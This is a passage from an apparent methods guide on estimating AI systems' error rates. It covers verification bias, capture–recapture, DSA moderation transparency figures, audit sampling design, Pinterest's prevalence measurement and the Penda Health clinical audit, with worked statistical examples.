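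Some overrides, appeals and complaints don't reflect errors. An employee may override a correct recommendation, and a customer may complain about an answer only because it is unwelcome. The operator should therefore check each case against its written rule before counting it as an error.

### Why operators rely on these records anyway

Reports cost little to collect and can arrive within hours. Any answer can be reported, so reports can include serious errors too rare to be likely to appear in an ordinary sample. If users report one in twenty of the assistant's 2,000 dangerous answers a month, the operator gets 100 examples to study each month. Users can also report kinds of failure that the benchmark's writers didn't think of.

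Meta uses appeals to help detect faults in its automated tools. Its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) says that the company tracks how many actions a new tool takes, how many users appeal and how often the appeals succeed. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate. For an AI tool, they either send a sample of its recent results to human labellers or, if something has clearly broken, withdraw it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. A quarterly audit could easily miss such a fault, but appeals would probably rise while it lasted.

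An alarm based on user reports works even if nobody knows what share of errors users report, as long as that share stays roughly constant, but estimating the error rate from those reports requires knowing the share.

### Verification bias and how to correct it

Suppose 200,000 of the month's answers reach staff through escalations and complaints. Staff check all of them and find 40,000 errors. The operator could report that 20% of the reviewed answers were wrong, or that staff found errors in 0.4% of all answers. The true rate is 2%. The 20% figure is too high because people mostly escalate answers that look wrong, and the 0.4% figure is too low because it treats the other 9.8 million answers as correct, when 160,000 of them are wrong.

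This distortion is verification bias, which arises when the outputs that people check differ from those they leave unchecked. Reviewing more complaints won't remove it, so the operator needs to check some outputs that nobody complained about.

It can do so with a random sample of 2,000 of the unreviewed answers. About 1.63% of those answers are wrong, so the sample should contain about 33 errors, or 1.65%. The operator then weights each group's error rate by its share of traffic:

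0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1.65% = 0.4% + 1.6% = 2.0%

Each sampled answer represents 4,900 in the log, so the 33 errors represent about 162,000 wrong answers. The 95% interval for the combined rate is about 1.6% to 2.7%. All of that uncertainty comes from the sample, because staff checked every answer in the other group. Adding 2,000 sampled answers to the 200,000 increases the number of reviews by only 1% and raises the estimate from 0.4% to 2.0%.

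Studies of medical tests have the same problem. Patients with a suspicious scan usually get a biopsy, while most patients with a clear scan don't. A study that includes only patients who had a biopsy will therefore make the scan appear to catch nearly every case. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. For each scan result, it applies the disease rate among patients who had a biopsy to all patients with that result. The scan's sensitivity and specificity are then calculated from the resulting totals.

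For the assistant, a complaint or escalation corresponds to the suspicious scan. Staff have now checked 202,000 answers and found 40,033 errors, of which users or colleagues had flagged 40,000. Based on the checked answers alone, flagging has a sensitivity of 99.9%. Its specificity is only 1.2%, because just 1,967 of the 161,967 correct answers checked were unflagged. When the unflagged sample is scaled up to all 9.8 million unflagged answers, flagging catches 40,000 of about 201,700 errors, a sensitivity of 20%, and its specificity rises to 98.4%.

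The correction assumes that, among answers with the same flag status, wrong answers are as likely to be checked as right ones. A random sample guarantees this. If staff pick 2,000 unflagged answers because they look suspicious and find 100 errors, the same formula gives 5.3%. The operator can still correct the estimate if it knows how staff chose the answers. For example, if they checked a larger share of hard questions than routine ones but chose at random within each group, the operator can apply the formula to each group separately. If they followed hunches, no formula can correct the estimate. The correction also assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are correct.

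### Capture–recapture

An operator without a random sample can try to estimate the number of uncaught errors from the overlap between the errors caught by two channels. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If 5% is, the first catch was probably about 5% of the fish in the lake.

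Suppose the assistant's users report 10,000 wrong answers. A separate check by staff finds 8,000, and 400 of these are among the ones that users reported. Users therefore caught 5% of the errors that staff found. If they also caught 5% of all errors, the total is 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000. In general,

N = a × b / m

where N is the total number of errors, a and b are the numbers that each channel found, and m is the number that both found. Random error is modest here, with a 95% interval of about 181,000 to 219,000.

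The formula requires the channels to be independent, meaning that errors reported by users are no more likely than other errors to turn up in the staff check. That is rarely true, because users and staff both tend to notice absurd answers and may both miss subtle mistakes. If the two channels share 1,600 errors instead of 400, the estimate falls to 50,000.

That result can arise even though the true total is still 200,000. Suppose 50,000 of the errors are conspicuous, and neither channel ever catches the other 150,000. Users catch 20% of the conspicuous errors and staff catch 16%, so both catch 3.2%, or 1,600. The formula then gives an estimate of 50,000, which is correct for the conspicuous errors but omits the rest. Its 95% interval is very narrow, about 48,000 to 52,000, which makes this estimate look more trustworthy than the earlier, correct one.

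The estimate can also be too high. If users mostly notice wrong delivery dates and staff mostly notice breaches of company policy, few errors will appear in both channels, and a smaller overlap raises the estimate. An overlap of 200, for example, would imply 400,000 errors. The estimate also rises if the operator doesn't recognise that two reports concern the same answer, so every logged answer needs an identifier that both channels record.

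The two channels are independent if one of them is a random audit. If auditors check 10,000 random answers and find 200 errors, 10 of which users had reported, then users report about 5% of errors. The audit alone gives the error rate, but the operator can use the reporting rate to interpret the number of user reports in later months. The estimate of the reporting rate is imprecise because it rests on only ten matches, and its 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%.

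### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has made a large amount of internal review data public. It requires online platforms to give users reasons for removing or restricting content and to let users appeal. According to the European Commission, platforms must also publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation.

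*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common template that platforms have had to use since July 2025. The first reports in the new format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The template includes three indicators. Accuracy is the share of decisions that were right, precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of violating items that the system caught. Each platform decides how to calculate them and must describe its method.

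*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. Three of them appear below. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming that each platform used the same set of items for all its indicators.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items in the set |
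|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% at most |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | 1.1% |

If TikTok's system checks 1,000 violating items, a recall of 93.8% means it removes 938 and misses 62. A precision of 97.6% means it also wrongly removes 23 harmless items, for a total of 85 mistakes. If those mistakes are 8.2% of the set, the set has about 1,037 items. Only 37 of them are harmless, and the system removed 23 of those. TikTok's 91.8% therefore can't be the system's accuracy across ordinary videos, unless nearly all videos on TikTok break the rules.

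Ranking the platforms by accuracy would be meaningless. YouTube's accuracy is high because almost everything in its set is harmless, so a system that removed nothing would also be right about 98.9% of the time. Its reported recall means that its system caught about three of every 2,000 violating items. For advertisements, YouTube reports a recall of 99.96%. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its system missed almost half of the violating content. Snapchat's accuracy of 84% can't come from the same set as its other two figures (94% and 95%), which imply an accuracy of at least 90%.

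How a platform checks its decisions matters as much as which decisions it measures. The trade site Global Dating Insights gives the same 97.6% for TikTok and describes it as the share of automated decisions that later checks confirmed. This is a fair estimate of precision if TikTok chooses the decisions to check at random. If it checks only those that users appeal and counts the rest as correct, the figure is too high. The move to the template may also have changed what TikTok measures. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. A fall to 91.8% would mean that the error rate rose about tenfold within six months, and a new definition is a likelier explanation.

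Meta's method before the template is easier to follow. It used the automation overturn rate, the share of automatically actioned content that Meta later restored, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. Meta calls this rate approximate because some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored. Facebook's precision of 96% for the following half-year is very close to 100% minus 4.1%, so Meta may have kept using the same measure. If so, every removal that was not reversed counts as correct in the 96%.

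Even the 4.1% depends heavily on what is counted in the denominator. Meta also published overturn rates for ordinary Facebook posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. Since all of these are higher than the overall rate, the total must include a lot of other material with a lower overturn rate.

### Successful appeals are not an error rate

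Appeals give much higher figures than the platforms' own indicators. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU, received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,000 posts after complaints, equal to 35% of the complaints and 3.3% of the removals. These percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals. The error rate for all removals was about 3.3% if every uncontested removal was right, and about 35% if uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones. The true rate is probably somewhere in this wide range, because people with a good case are more likely to complain.

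Neither the share of removals reversed nor the share of complaints that succeed reveals much on its own. Facebook restored about 2.5% of the posts it had removed under its cybersecurity rules and the same share of those it had removed as hateful conduct. But 94% of the cybersecurity complaints succeeded, compared with 12% of the hateful conduct complaints. The restoration rates match only because users contested 2.6% of the cybersecurity removals and 21% of the hateful conduct removals. It would be surprising if nearly all the uncontested cybersecurity removals were correct, and reviewing a random sample of them would show whether they were.

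The overturn rate counts only restorations, so it also misses posts that Facebook wrongly left up. When users complained that Facebook had left up an ordinary post they had reported, Facebook removed it in about 10% of cases.

Platforms lose more often the further a dispute goes. They reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent settlement bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of those bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That figure includes default rulings for users in cases where the platform didn't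 send the content. Only the cases in which the centre saw the content can show whether the platform was wrong. The rise in these percentages is consistent with users persisting when they have stronger cases, and none of the percentages can be used as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

Meta also publishes a worldwide measure that it calls enforcement precision. It averaged about 91% on Facebook at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about 9% of enforcement was mistaken, more than twice the 4.1% overturn rate. The two figures cover different places and periods, but one would expect a gap in this direction if many wrongful removals are never reversed. Meta's public summaries also report mistakes as a share of content, a much larger denominator than removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put mistakes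 at about one in ten removals and less than one in 1,000 pieces of content.

Outsiders who want to calculate their own error rates will find conflicting counts of decisions. Besides publishing reports, platforms send the Commission's public database a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources for actions platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service. YouTube's report listed about 30 million such actions on user content, while the database held 170,000. LinkedIn's figures were 4 million and 150,000. For the same number of errors, the error rate could be many times higher if calculated from the database rather than the report. Facebook's two counts, 172 million and 184 million, were close enough to use.

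### Reviewers who agree too easily

An override or a successful appeal requires a reviewer to disagree with the system. Reviewers who see mostly correct outputs may stop looking closely, which is known as over-reliance or automation bias. Suppose a clerk reads 10,000 of the assistant's drafts, 200 of which are wrong. If she catches 80% of the errors, she corrects 160 drafts, or 1.6%. If months later she is skimming and catches only 30% of the errors in a similar batch, she corrects 60 drafts, or 0.6%. The operator may conclude from the lower correction rate that the assistant has improved, even though its error rate is still 2%.

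Most of the alerts that Roseville's dispatchers and officers received were wrong, so they had good reason to check each one, and they stopped nobody over a misread plate. The clerk has less reason to check each draft, because she sees only one error in fifty.

In *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece in Insurance Thought Leadership, Matthew Arthurs imagines an insurer whose AI system goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. If the team still reads everything, each decision gets a fifth of the time, which makes careful reading harder. Arthurs also worries that such a firm will cut the share it reviews from 10% to 5%. That matters if the purpose is to stop individual mistakes before they do harm, but it is harmless for estimating an error rate, because a random sample of 250 decisions (5% of 5,000) gives a more precise estimate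 than one of 100 (10% of 1,000).

Reviewers' habits can greatly affect a measured rate. Meta's estimate of how common adult nudity was on Instagram rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process, which affected how people labelled the samples. This is not specific evidence that the reviewers had deferred to software.

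An operator can directly test whether reviewers rely too much on the system by giving them a random share of cases without its answers, then comparing their conclusions with the system's. If reviewers disagree with the system in 2% of these cases but correct only 0.6% of the drafts they see in normal work, they are probably letting errors through.

### Reasons to keep quiet

People who notice an error may not report it. Logging a correction takes an employee's time and doesn't help the customer she is serving. If managers treat a low override rate as proof that the new system is a success, she also has a reason to fix the mistake without reporting it. Users of online platforms take a small risk when they complain, because the DSA provides for suspending people who repeatedly submit manifestly unfounded complaints. This rule deters nuisance complaints, but it may also deter users who are unsure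 whether they are right.

Oversight rules can add to the problem. Arthurs cites NIST guidance that recommends keeping statistics on overrides, reported errors and complaints, and he recommends that a spike in overrides automatically trigger closer scrutiny. This is sensible, since a spike often means that something has changed. But a team that knows overrides will bring in the auditors can avoid an audit by recording fewer overrides. The operator can reduce that temptation by having someone outside the team regularly check a random sample of the answers that nobody flagged, so that unreported errors are also found.

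## Drawing and sizing a sample for human audit

An operator can correct the error rate from internal review by checking a random sample of the answers nobody flagged. It can also ignore the flags and sample the whole log. If every answer has the same chance of selection, the share of wrong answers in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the log.

### From the log to an interval

The operator starts by building the sampling frame, a table with one row for each of the month's 10 million answers. Staff have to remove test requests from their own engineers and decide whether to count both answers when a user asks the assistant to try again. They should also compare the number of rows with an independent count, such as the one used for billing. If the log loses answers when the servers are overloaded, no sample can include them, and they may be worse than the rest.

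A random number generator then picks 2,000 rows. Taking the first 2,000 answers on a Monday would be easier, but the resulting error rate would reflect only what people ask on Monday mornings. If the operator records the generator's seed (its starting number), someone else can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody swapped an awkward answer for an easier one.

Auditors need to see what the user saw, including the question, the earlier messages and the date. Software should hide anything that might sway them, such as a thumbs-down from the user, a colleague's correction or the system's confidence score. An auditor who sees a complaint next to an answer will look harder for a mistake. If the audit compares two versions of the system, auditors shouldn't know which one produced each answer.

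The auditor then labels the answer right or wrong by the written rule, or records that she can't decide. The operator shouldn't replace undecided answers with fresh ones, because the undecided answers are probably harder than average and replacing them would make the sample too easy. Auditors also make mistakes, which can bias the estimate even if the sample was drawn perfectly.

Suppose the auditors find 40 wrong answers among the 2,000. The estimated error rate p is 40/2,000 = 2.0%. For a sample of n answers, Wilson's interval is

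(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from about 147,000 to 271,000 wrong answers a month.

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), called the Wald interval. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) strongly discourage using it because it performs poorly for rates near zero, which are the rates one hopes to find. With one error in 200 answers, it runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, while Wilson's runs from 0.1% to 2.8%. With no errors in 200, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the system's error rate is certain to be zero. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact interval, which tends to be slightly too wide. For 40 errors in 2,000, the exact interval is almost the same as Wilson's.

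### What exclusions leave out

Operators often can't let auditors read everything. Suppose the assistant's operator has promised not to read private chats (10% of answers) or business customers' chats (15%), and deletes uploaded files too quickly for anyone to check the answers about them (5%). That leaves 7 million of the 10 million answers in the sampling frame. If auditors find 2% of their sample wrong, they can estimate that 140,000 of those 7 million answers are wrong, but the audit provides no information about the other 3 million.

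The excluded answers may well have a different error rate, because business customers may ask longer and more technical questions and the assistant can misread uploaded files. If 5% of the excluded answers are wrong, the overall rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.9%, or 290,000 wrong answers a month. A larger sample from the same frame would still give 2%, because it would still leave these answers out.

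The operator should therefore state the result as "2% of answers outside private chats, business accounts and uploaded files", and give the share of traffic that this covers. The operator can sometimes learn about some of the excluded traffic in other ways. A business customer's own staff could audit a random sample by the same rule, and a benchmark with attached files would give a rough idea of how the assistant handles them. Asking users to volunteer their private chats is less useful, since people who agree may use the assistant for different things than people who refuse.

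### How many answers to check

The required sample size depends on the margin of error e that the operator will accept:

n = z²p(1 − p)/e²

For a rate near 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, this gives 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² = 3,012 answers. Because the margin is squared, halving it to a quarter of a point quadruples the sample to about 12,000. At five minutes an answer, that would raise the work from about 250 hours to about 1,000. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, a paper from Amazon by Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, reports that human audits become extremely expensive when a business wants tight, frequent control of its quality figures.

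The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the log unless the sample is a large part of it. For a log of N answers, the operator can divide the initial sample size, n, by 1 + (n − 1)/N. This reduces a sample of 3,012 to 3,011 for a log of 10 million answers and leaves it at 3,012 for a billion. For a batch of 1,000 answers, checking about 750 would be enough.

The formula also requires a guess at the error rate the audit will measure. If the operator plans for 2% and the true rate is 4%, a sample of 3,012 will have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.5. Last month's rate is a reasonable guess. For a first audit, the operator can check a few hundred answers, use the result to calculate the sample size, and then draw the rest.

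In practice, people often choose sample sizes without such a calculation. Klie and colleagues studied how people check the labelled data used to train and test AI systems, and say the sample sizes are usually ad hoc and too small. They calculate that if 5% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, checking 100 of them gives a margin of error of about 4 points. An estimate of 5% from such a check therefore has an interval of about 1% to 9%.

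### When the auditors find no errors

A sample without errors still leaves room for some in the log. If a share p of all answers is wrong, one random answer is correct with probability 1 − p, and n random answers are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no errors in 2,000 answers, the limit is 3/2,000 = 0.15%, so the assistant could still be giving 15,000 wrong answers a month. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, auditors would have to check 30,000 answers and find no errors.

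### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample of the assistant's answers contains about nine routine answers for every hard one. The operator can do better by sorting the log into two strata, routine and hard, drawing a random sample from each, and weighting each error rate by its stratum's share of traffic, as with a benchmark.

The best allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes each stratum's sample proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), where w is the stratum's share of traffic and p is its error rate. The square root measures how much single answers vary. If almost every answer is right, a few checks show nearly as much as many. For the assistant:

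| Stratum | Share of traffic | Error rate | w√(p(1 − p)) | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% | 0.0895 | 74% |
| Hard | 10% | 11% | 0.0313 | 26% |

With this allocation, the operator needs about 2,240 answers for a margin of error of half a percentage point, a quarter fewer than the 3,012 needed with a simple random sample. Most of the reduction comes from oversampling the hard questions, since stratifying while keeping them at 10% of the sample would cut the sample by only 5%.

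An operator can also oversample hard questions too much. If they made up 80% of the sample, the operator would need more than 6,300 answers, twice as many as without strata, because the few routine answers would have to represent nine-tenths of the traffic.

To stratify, the operator must use software to sort all 10 million answers into groups before drawing the samples. Sorting mistakes don't bias the estimate as long as the operator uses the same groups to calculate traffic shares and to draw samples. But if the software puts some hard questions in the routine group, that group's measured error rate rises and the saving from stratifying shrinks.

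### Unequal chances of selection

The operator can give each answer its own chance of selection, for example based on a classifier's risk score, instead of sorting answers into a few groups. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator then corrects for the unequal chances by counting each wrong answer in the sample as 1/π wrong answers, where π is that answer's chance of selection.

Suppose a small log has 1,000 answers, whose chances of selection range from 5% to 50%, and auditors find four wrong answers in the sample:

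| Wrong answer | Chance of selection | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2 |
| B | 50% | 2 |
| C | 20% | 5 |
| D | 5% | 20 |

The estimate is 29 wrong answers in the log, or 2.9%. The method is unbiased because every wrong answer with a nonzero chance of selection adds, on average, exactly one to the estimated total. For example, a wrong answer with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 when drawn, which happens in one draw out of 20. If the operator never samples some group of answers, weighting cannot account for the errors in that group.

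The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that one wrong answer with a low chance of selection can dominate the estimate. Answer D accounts for 20 of the 29 estimated errors. If the operator selects each answer independently, the standard error is about 20, and D accounts for 94% of the variance. Unequal chances therefore help only if the risk score is good enough that answers with a low chance of selection are rarely wrong.

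### Pinterest's daily measurement

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a large system of this kind at Pinterest, a website for sharing and collecting images. The system estimates what share of each day's views go to content that breaks a given rule. By the time of the paper, Pinterest had run it daily for over a year across several policy areas.

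The unit is a view because an image that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody opens. Sadinle and colleagues make the same choice for Amazon's catalogue, estimating the share of customer attention that goes to products with a defect. Counting products instead can give a very different rate. If 1% of products have a wrong description but those products attract 10% of visits, the error rate is 1% per product and 10% per visit.

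Pinterest draws items from its log of views. In the standard version, an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the company's existing safety models. If two items have 1,000 views each and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is nine times as likely to enter the sample, but it counts one-ninth as much in the estimate each time it is drawn. Items without a score can be given the day's median score so that new content can still be sampled. A language model then labels the sampled items, and people check a random subset of its labels.

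The score affects only which items Pinterest checks. If the safety model gets worse, more of the violating items in the sample have low scores and therefore large weights, which widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate. When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side to confirm that the estimates agree within their margins of error.

Using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample 6-fold in one policy area and about 11-fold in two others, compared with sampling by views alone. The number of labels needed doesn't fall by the same factor, because each of those items now gets a smaller weight in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues therefore also track the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 draws have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100,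 the effective sample size is 199²/10,099, or about 4, so the hundred labels give an estimate about as precise as four labels from a simple random sample would.

The system uses between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area. With these, Pinterest can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% in the rate from one week to the next. For the assistant, a 5% relative change would be a rise from 2% to 2.1%. To detect that with the same reliability, the operator would need simple random samples of about 315,000 answers in each of the two weeks, far more than human auditors could review.

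The same daily sample also gives rates by country, by the age of the content and by the part of the site where people saw it. Pinterest stores the breakdown of views for each sampled item, so it does not need a new sample for each question, although the intervals are wider for small groups.

Dobi and colleagues keep the rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a 6% change concerns a thousand views or a million. They also write that, in many policy areas, ambiguous cases and shifts in what people post contribute more to day-to-day changes than sampling error does. Extra labels don't help with the ambiguity or the shifts. Their estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is further evidence that an operator can't infer its error rate from complaints.

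### Several answers from one user

The sample-size formula assumes that the sampled answers are independent. Suppose the operator instead draws 200 conversations at random and audits all ten answers in each. It still has 2,000 answers, but wrong answers tend to cluster in the same conversations, so after the first few answers in a conversation, the rest add little new information.

The design effect measures this loss:

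1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per conversation, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the answers within a conversation are. It is 0 if they are independent, and 1 if each conversation's answers are always all correct or all wrong. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would estimate the error rate with the same precision.

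If each conversation consists of either ten routine or ten hard questions, and errors are otherwise independent, ρ is about 0.05. The design effect is 1.4, so the 2,000 answers give an estimate as precise as about 1,400 independent ones would. If 5% of conversations contain exactly four wrong answers each and the rest contain none, ρ is 0.32 and the design effect is 3.9. The 2,000 answers are equivalent to only about 520 independent ones, and the margin of error is 1.2 points instead of 0.6. An operator who applied Wilson's formula to the 2,000 answers without adjusting for this would report an interval about half as wide as it should be.

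Drawing single answers from the whole log avoids the problem. With a million conversations of ten answers each, a random sample of 2,000 answers will contain only about two pairs from the same conversation. But an auditor often has to read the whole conversation to judge one answer, and judging the other nine may then take little extra time.

Suppose auditing a whole conversation of ten answers takes as long as auditing four single answers from different conversations. With a design effect of 1.4, the ten answers are worth about seven independent ones, so auditing whole conversations is more efficient. With a design effect of 3.9, they are worth fewer than three, so auditing four single answers gives more information. The operator can estimate ρ from a pilot of perhaps a hundred conversations.

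### Acceptance sampling

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether the error rate is low enough. Factories have long used acceptance sampling for this. An inspector checks a sample from a batch and rejects the whole batch if more than a set number of items are defective. This gives a pass or a fail but doesn't estimate the defect rate.

The operator sets two error rates, one at which the assistant should nearly always pass and one at which it should nearly always fail. Suppose the assistant should pass at least 95% of the time if 1% of its answers are wrong, and at most 10% of the time if 3% are wrong. Checking 392 answers and passing the assistant if no more than seven are wrong meets both conditions. That is about half the roughly 750 answers needed to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point.

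However, the verdict is arbitrary when a system's true error rate lies between the two limits. The assistant's true rate is 2%, so it has a 48% chance of passing, and it could pass in March and fail in April even if nothing about it changed. Klie and colleagues call this range the indifference zone. An operator whose system is likely to fall within it should estimate the rate instead, or move the limits closer together and accept a larger sample.

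Sequential sampling is the most efficient form of acceptance sampling. The inspector checks one item at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to pass or fail the batch. Klie and colleagues calculate that, for batches of 1,000, acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than a confidence interval, and the saving can be larger when the quality is clearly bad. They simulated the method on a dataset of sentences in which people had marked names, with errors in 6.4% of the sentences. Under a strict plan meant to pass batches with a 1% error rate and fail those with 3%, sequential sampling stopped after 92 sentences on average. A pass-or-fail decision from a fixed-size sample needed 585 sentences, and a confidence interval of plus or minus one percentage point needed at least 803.

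On a second dataset, of texts labelled positive or negative, the error rate was 2.0%, in the middle of the indifference zone. The sequential plan that needed the fewest checks took 462 on average, and the verdicts were inconclusive. Sequential plans therefore save the most checks when a system's quality is obvious, which makes them more useful for a routine monthly check than for a close decision.

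### The Penda Health audit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) used a sampled human audit to study an AI tool in daily medical practice. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship see most patients. As the clinician fills in a patient's record, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends it to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The tool then shows a green signal if there is no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal but can ignore the advice.

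Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, so 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda recorded 87,931 visits. The researchers excluded one clinic outside Nairobi County and several kinds of visit, including telemedicine, dental care and routine baby checks. In 40,745 of the remaining 52,409 visits, the patient had agreed to research use of the data. The sampling frame covers these 40,745 visits, or 46% of the total, and the results may not hold for the rest.

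The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 from the eligible visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records with patients' names removed. They knew what resources the clinics had but nothing about the tool or the study. They used written descriptions to grade the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

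Two physicians independently graded 1,387 of the visits. They often disagreed, and each verdict counted as half. Including the second grades, the panel filled in 7,053 forms. If each form took ten minutes, the grading took about 1,175 hours, or seven months of full-time work for one physician.

The main comparison covers visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below follow from the reductions Korom and colleagues report and the number of errors they expect the tool to prevent in Penda's 400,000 visits a year.

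| Visits with an error in | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Visits to the same clinician aren't independent, for the same reason that answers in one conversation aren't. Korom and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a model that groups visits by clinician and adjusts for the clinic and the patient's age, sex and form of payment. The reductions for diagnosis and treatment barely changed. The reduction for history fell to 25%, and the reduction for tests was no longer statistically significant.

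These are the clinicians' error rates, and the difference between the two groups measures how much the tool helped. The rates depend heavily on the rule for counting errors. Prescribing an antibiotic that works against more kinds of bacteria than necessary can count as a treatment error, so the 57% doesn't mean that most patients were harmed. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

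The physicians could only judge what clinicians had written down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so part of the improvement in histories may come from better record-keeping. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and employed several of the researchers, but the physicians didn't know which visits involved the tool, so they could hardly have favoured it on purpose.

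The audit also gives some idea of the tool's own mistakes. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last signal on the diagnosis was green, and in 46.2% where it was red. By their standard, more than half of those final red signals were therefore about an acceptable diagnosis. For tests, the signal's colour had no clear relation to the physicians' verdicts.

Penda had audited an earlier version of the tool more directly. Its quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases from early use and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the tool's outputs could still have been harmful. Clinicians used that version in about 60% of visits. With 400,000 visits a year and one output per visit, a 3% rate would mean about 7,200 harmful outputs a year.

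## Mistakes made by the human auditors

The sample-size formulas treat every auditor's verdict as correct, but physicians who graded the same visit in the Penda audit often disagreed. An operator can adjust the estimated error rate for missed errors and false alarms if it knows how often they happen.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Auditors mark an answer as wrong either because they have caught a real error or because they have misjudged a correct answer. Let p be the true error rate, Se the auditors' sensitivity and Sp their specificity. The share of answers they mark as wrong, q, is on average

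q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

If the assistant's true error rate is 2% and its auditors have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, they will report an error rate of 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.58%. With a specificity of 97%, they will report 4.54%, and almost two-thirds of their findings will be false alarms. With a specificity of 99.6%, they will report about 2%, which is correct only because the false alarms offset the one in five errors they miss.

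These figures are realistic for people who read a lot of text. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Bobrovitz et al., 2025) found that pairs of human reviewers picking out the relevant papers for a review of medical evidence had a sensitivity of 81.7% and a specificity of 98.1%. Auditors with the same accuracy would report an error rate of 3.5% for the assistant.

Solving the equation for p gives the true rate:

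p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. It gives (0.0258 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 2% for the first pair of auditors' figures and (0.0454 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 2% for the second.

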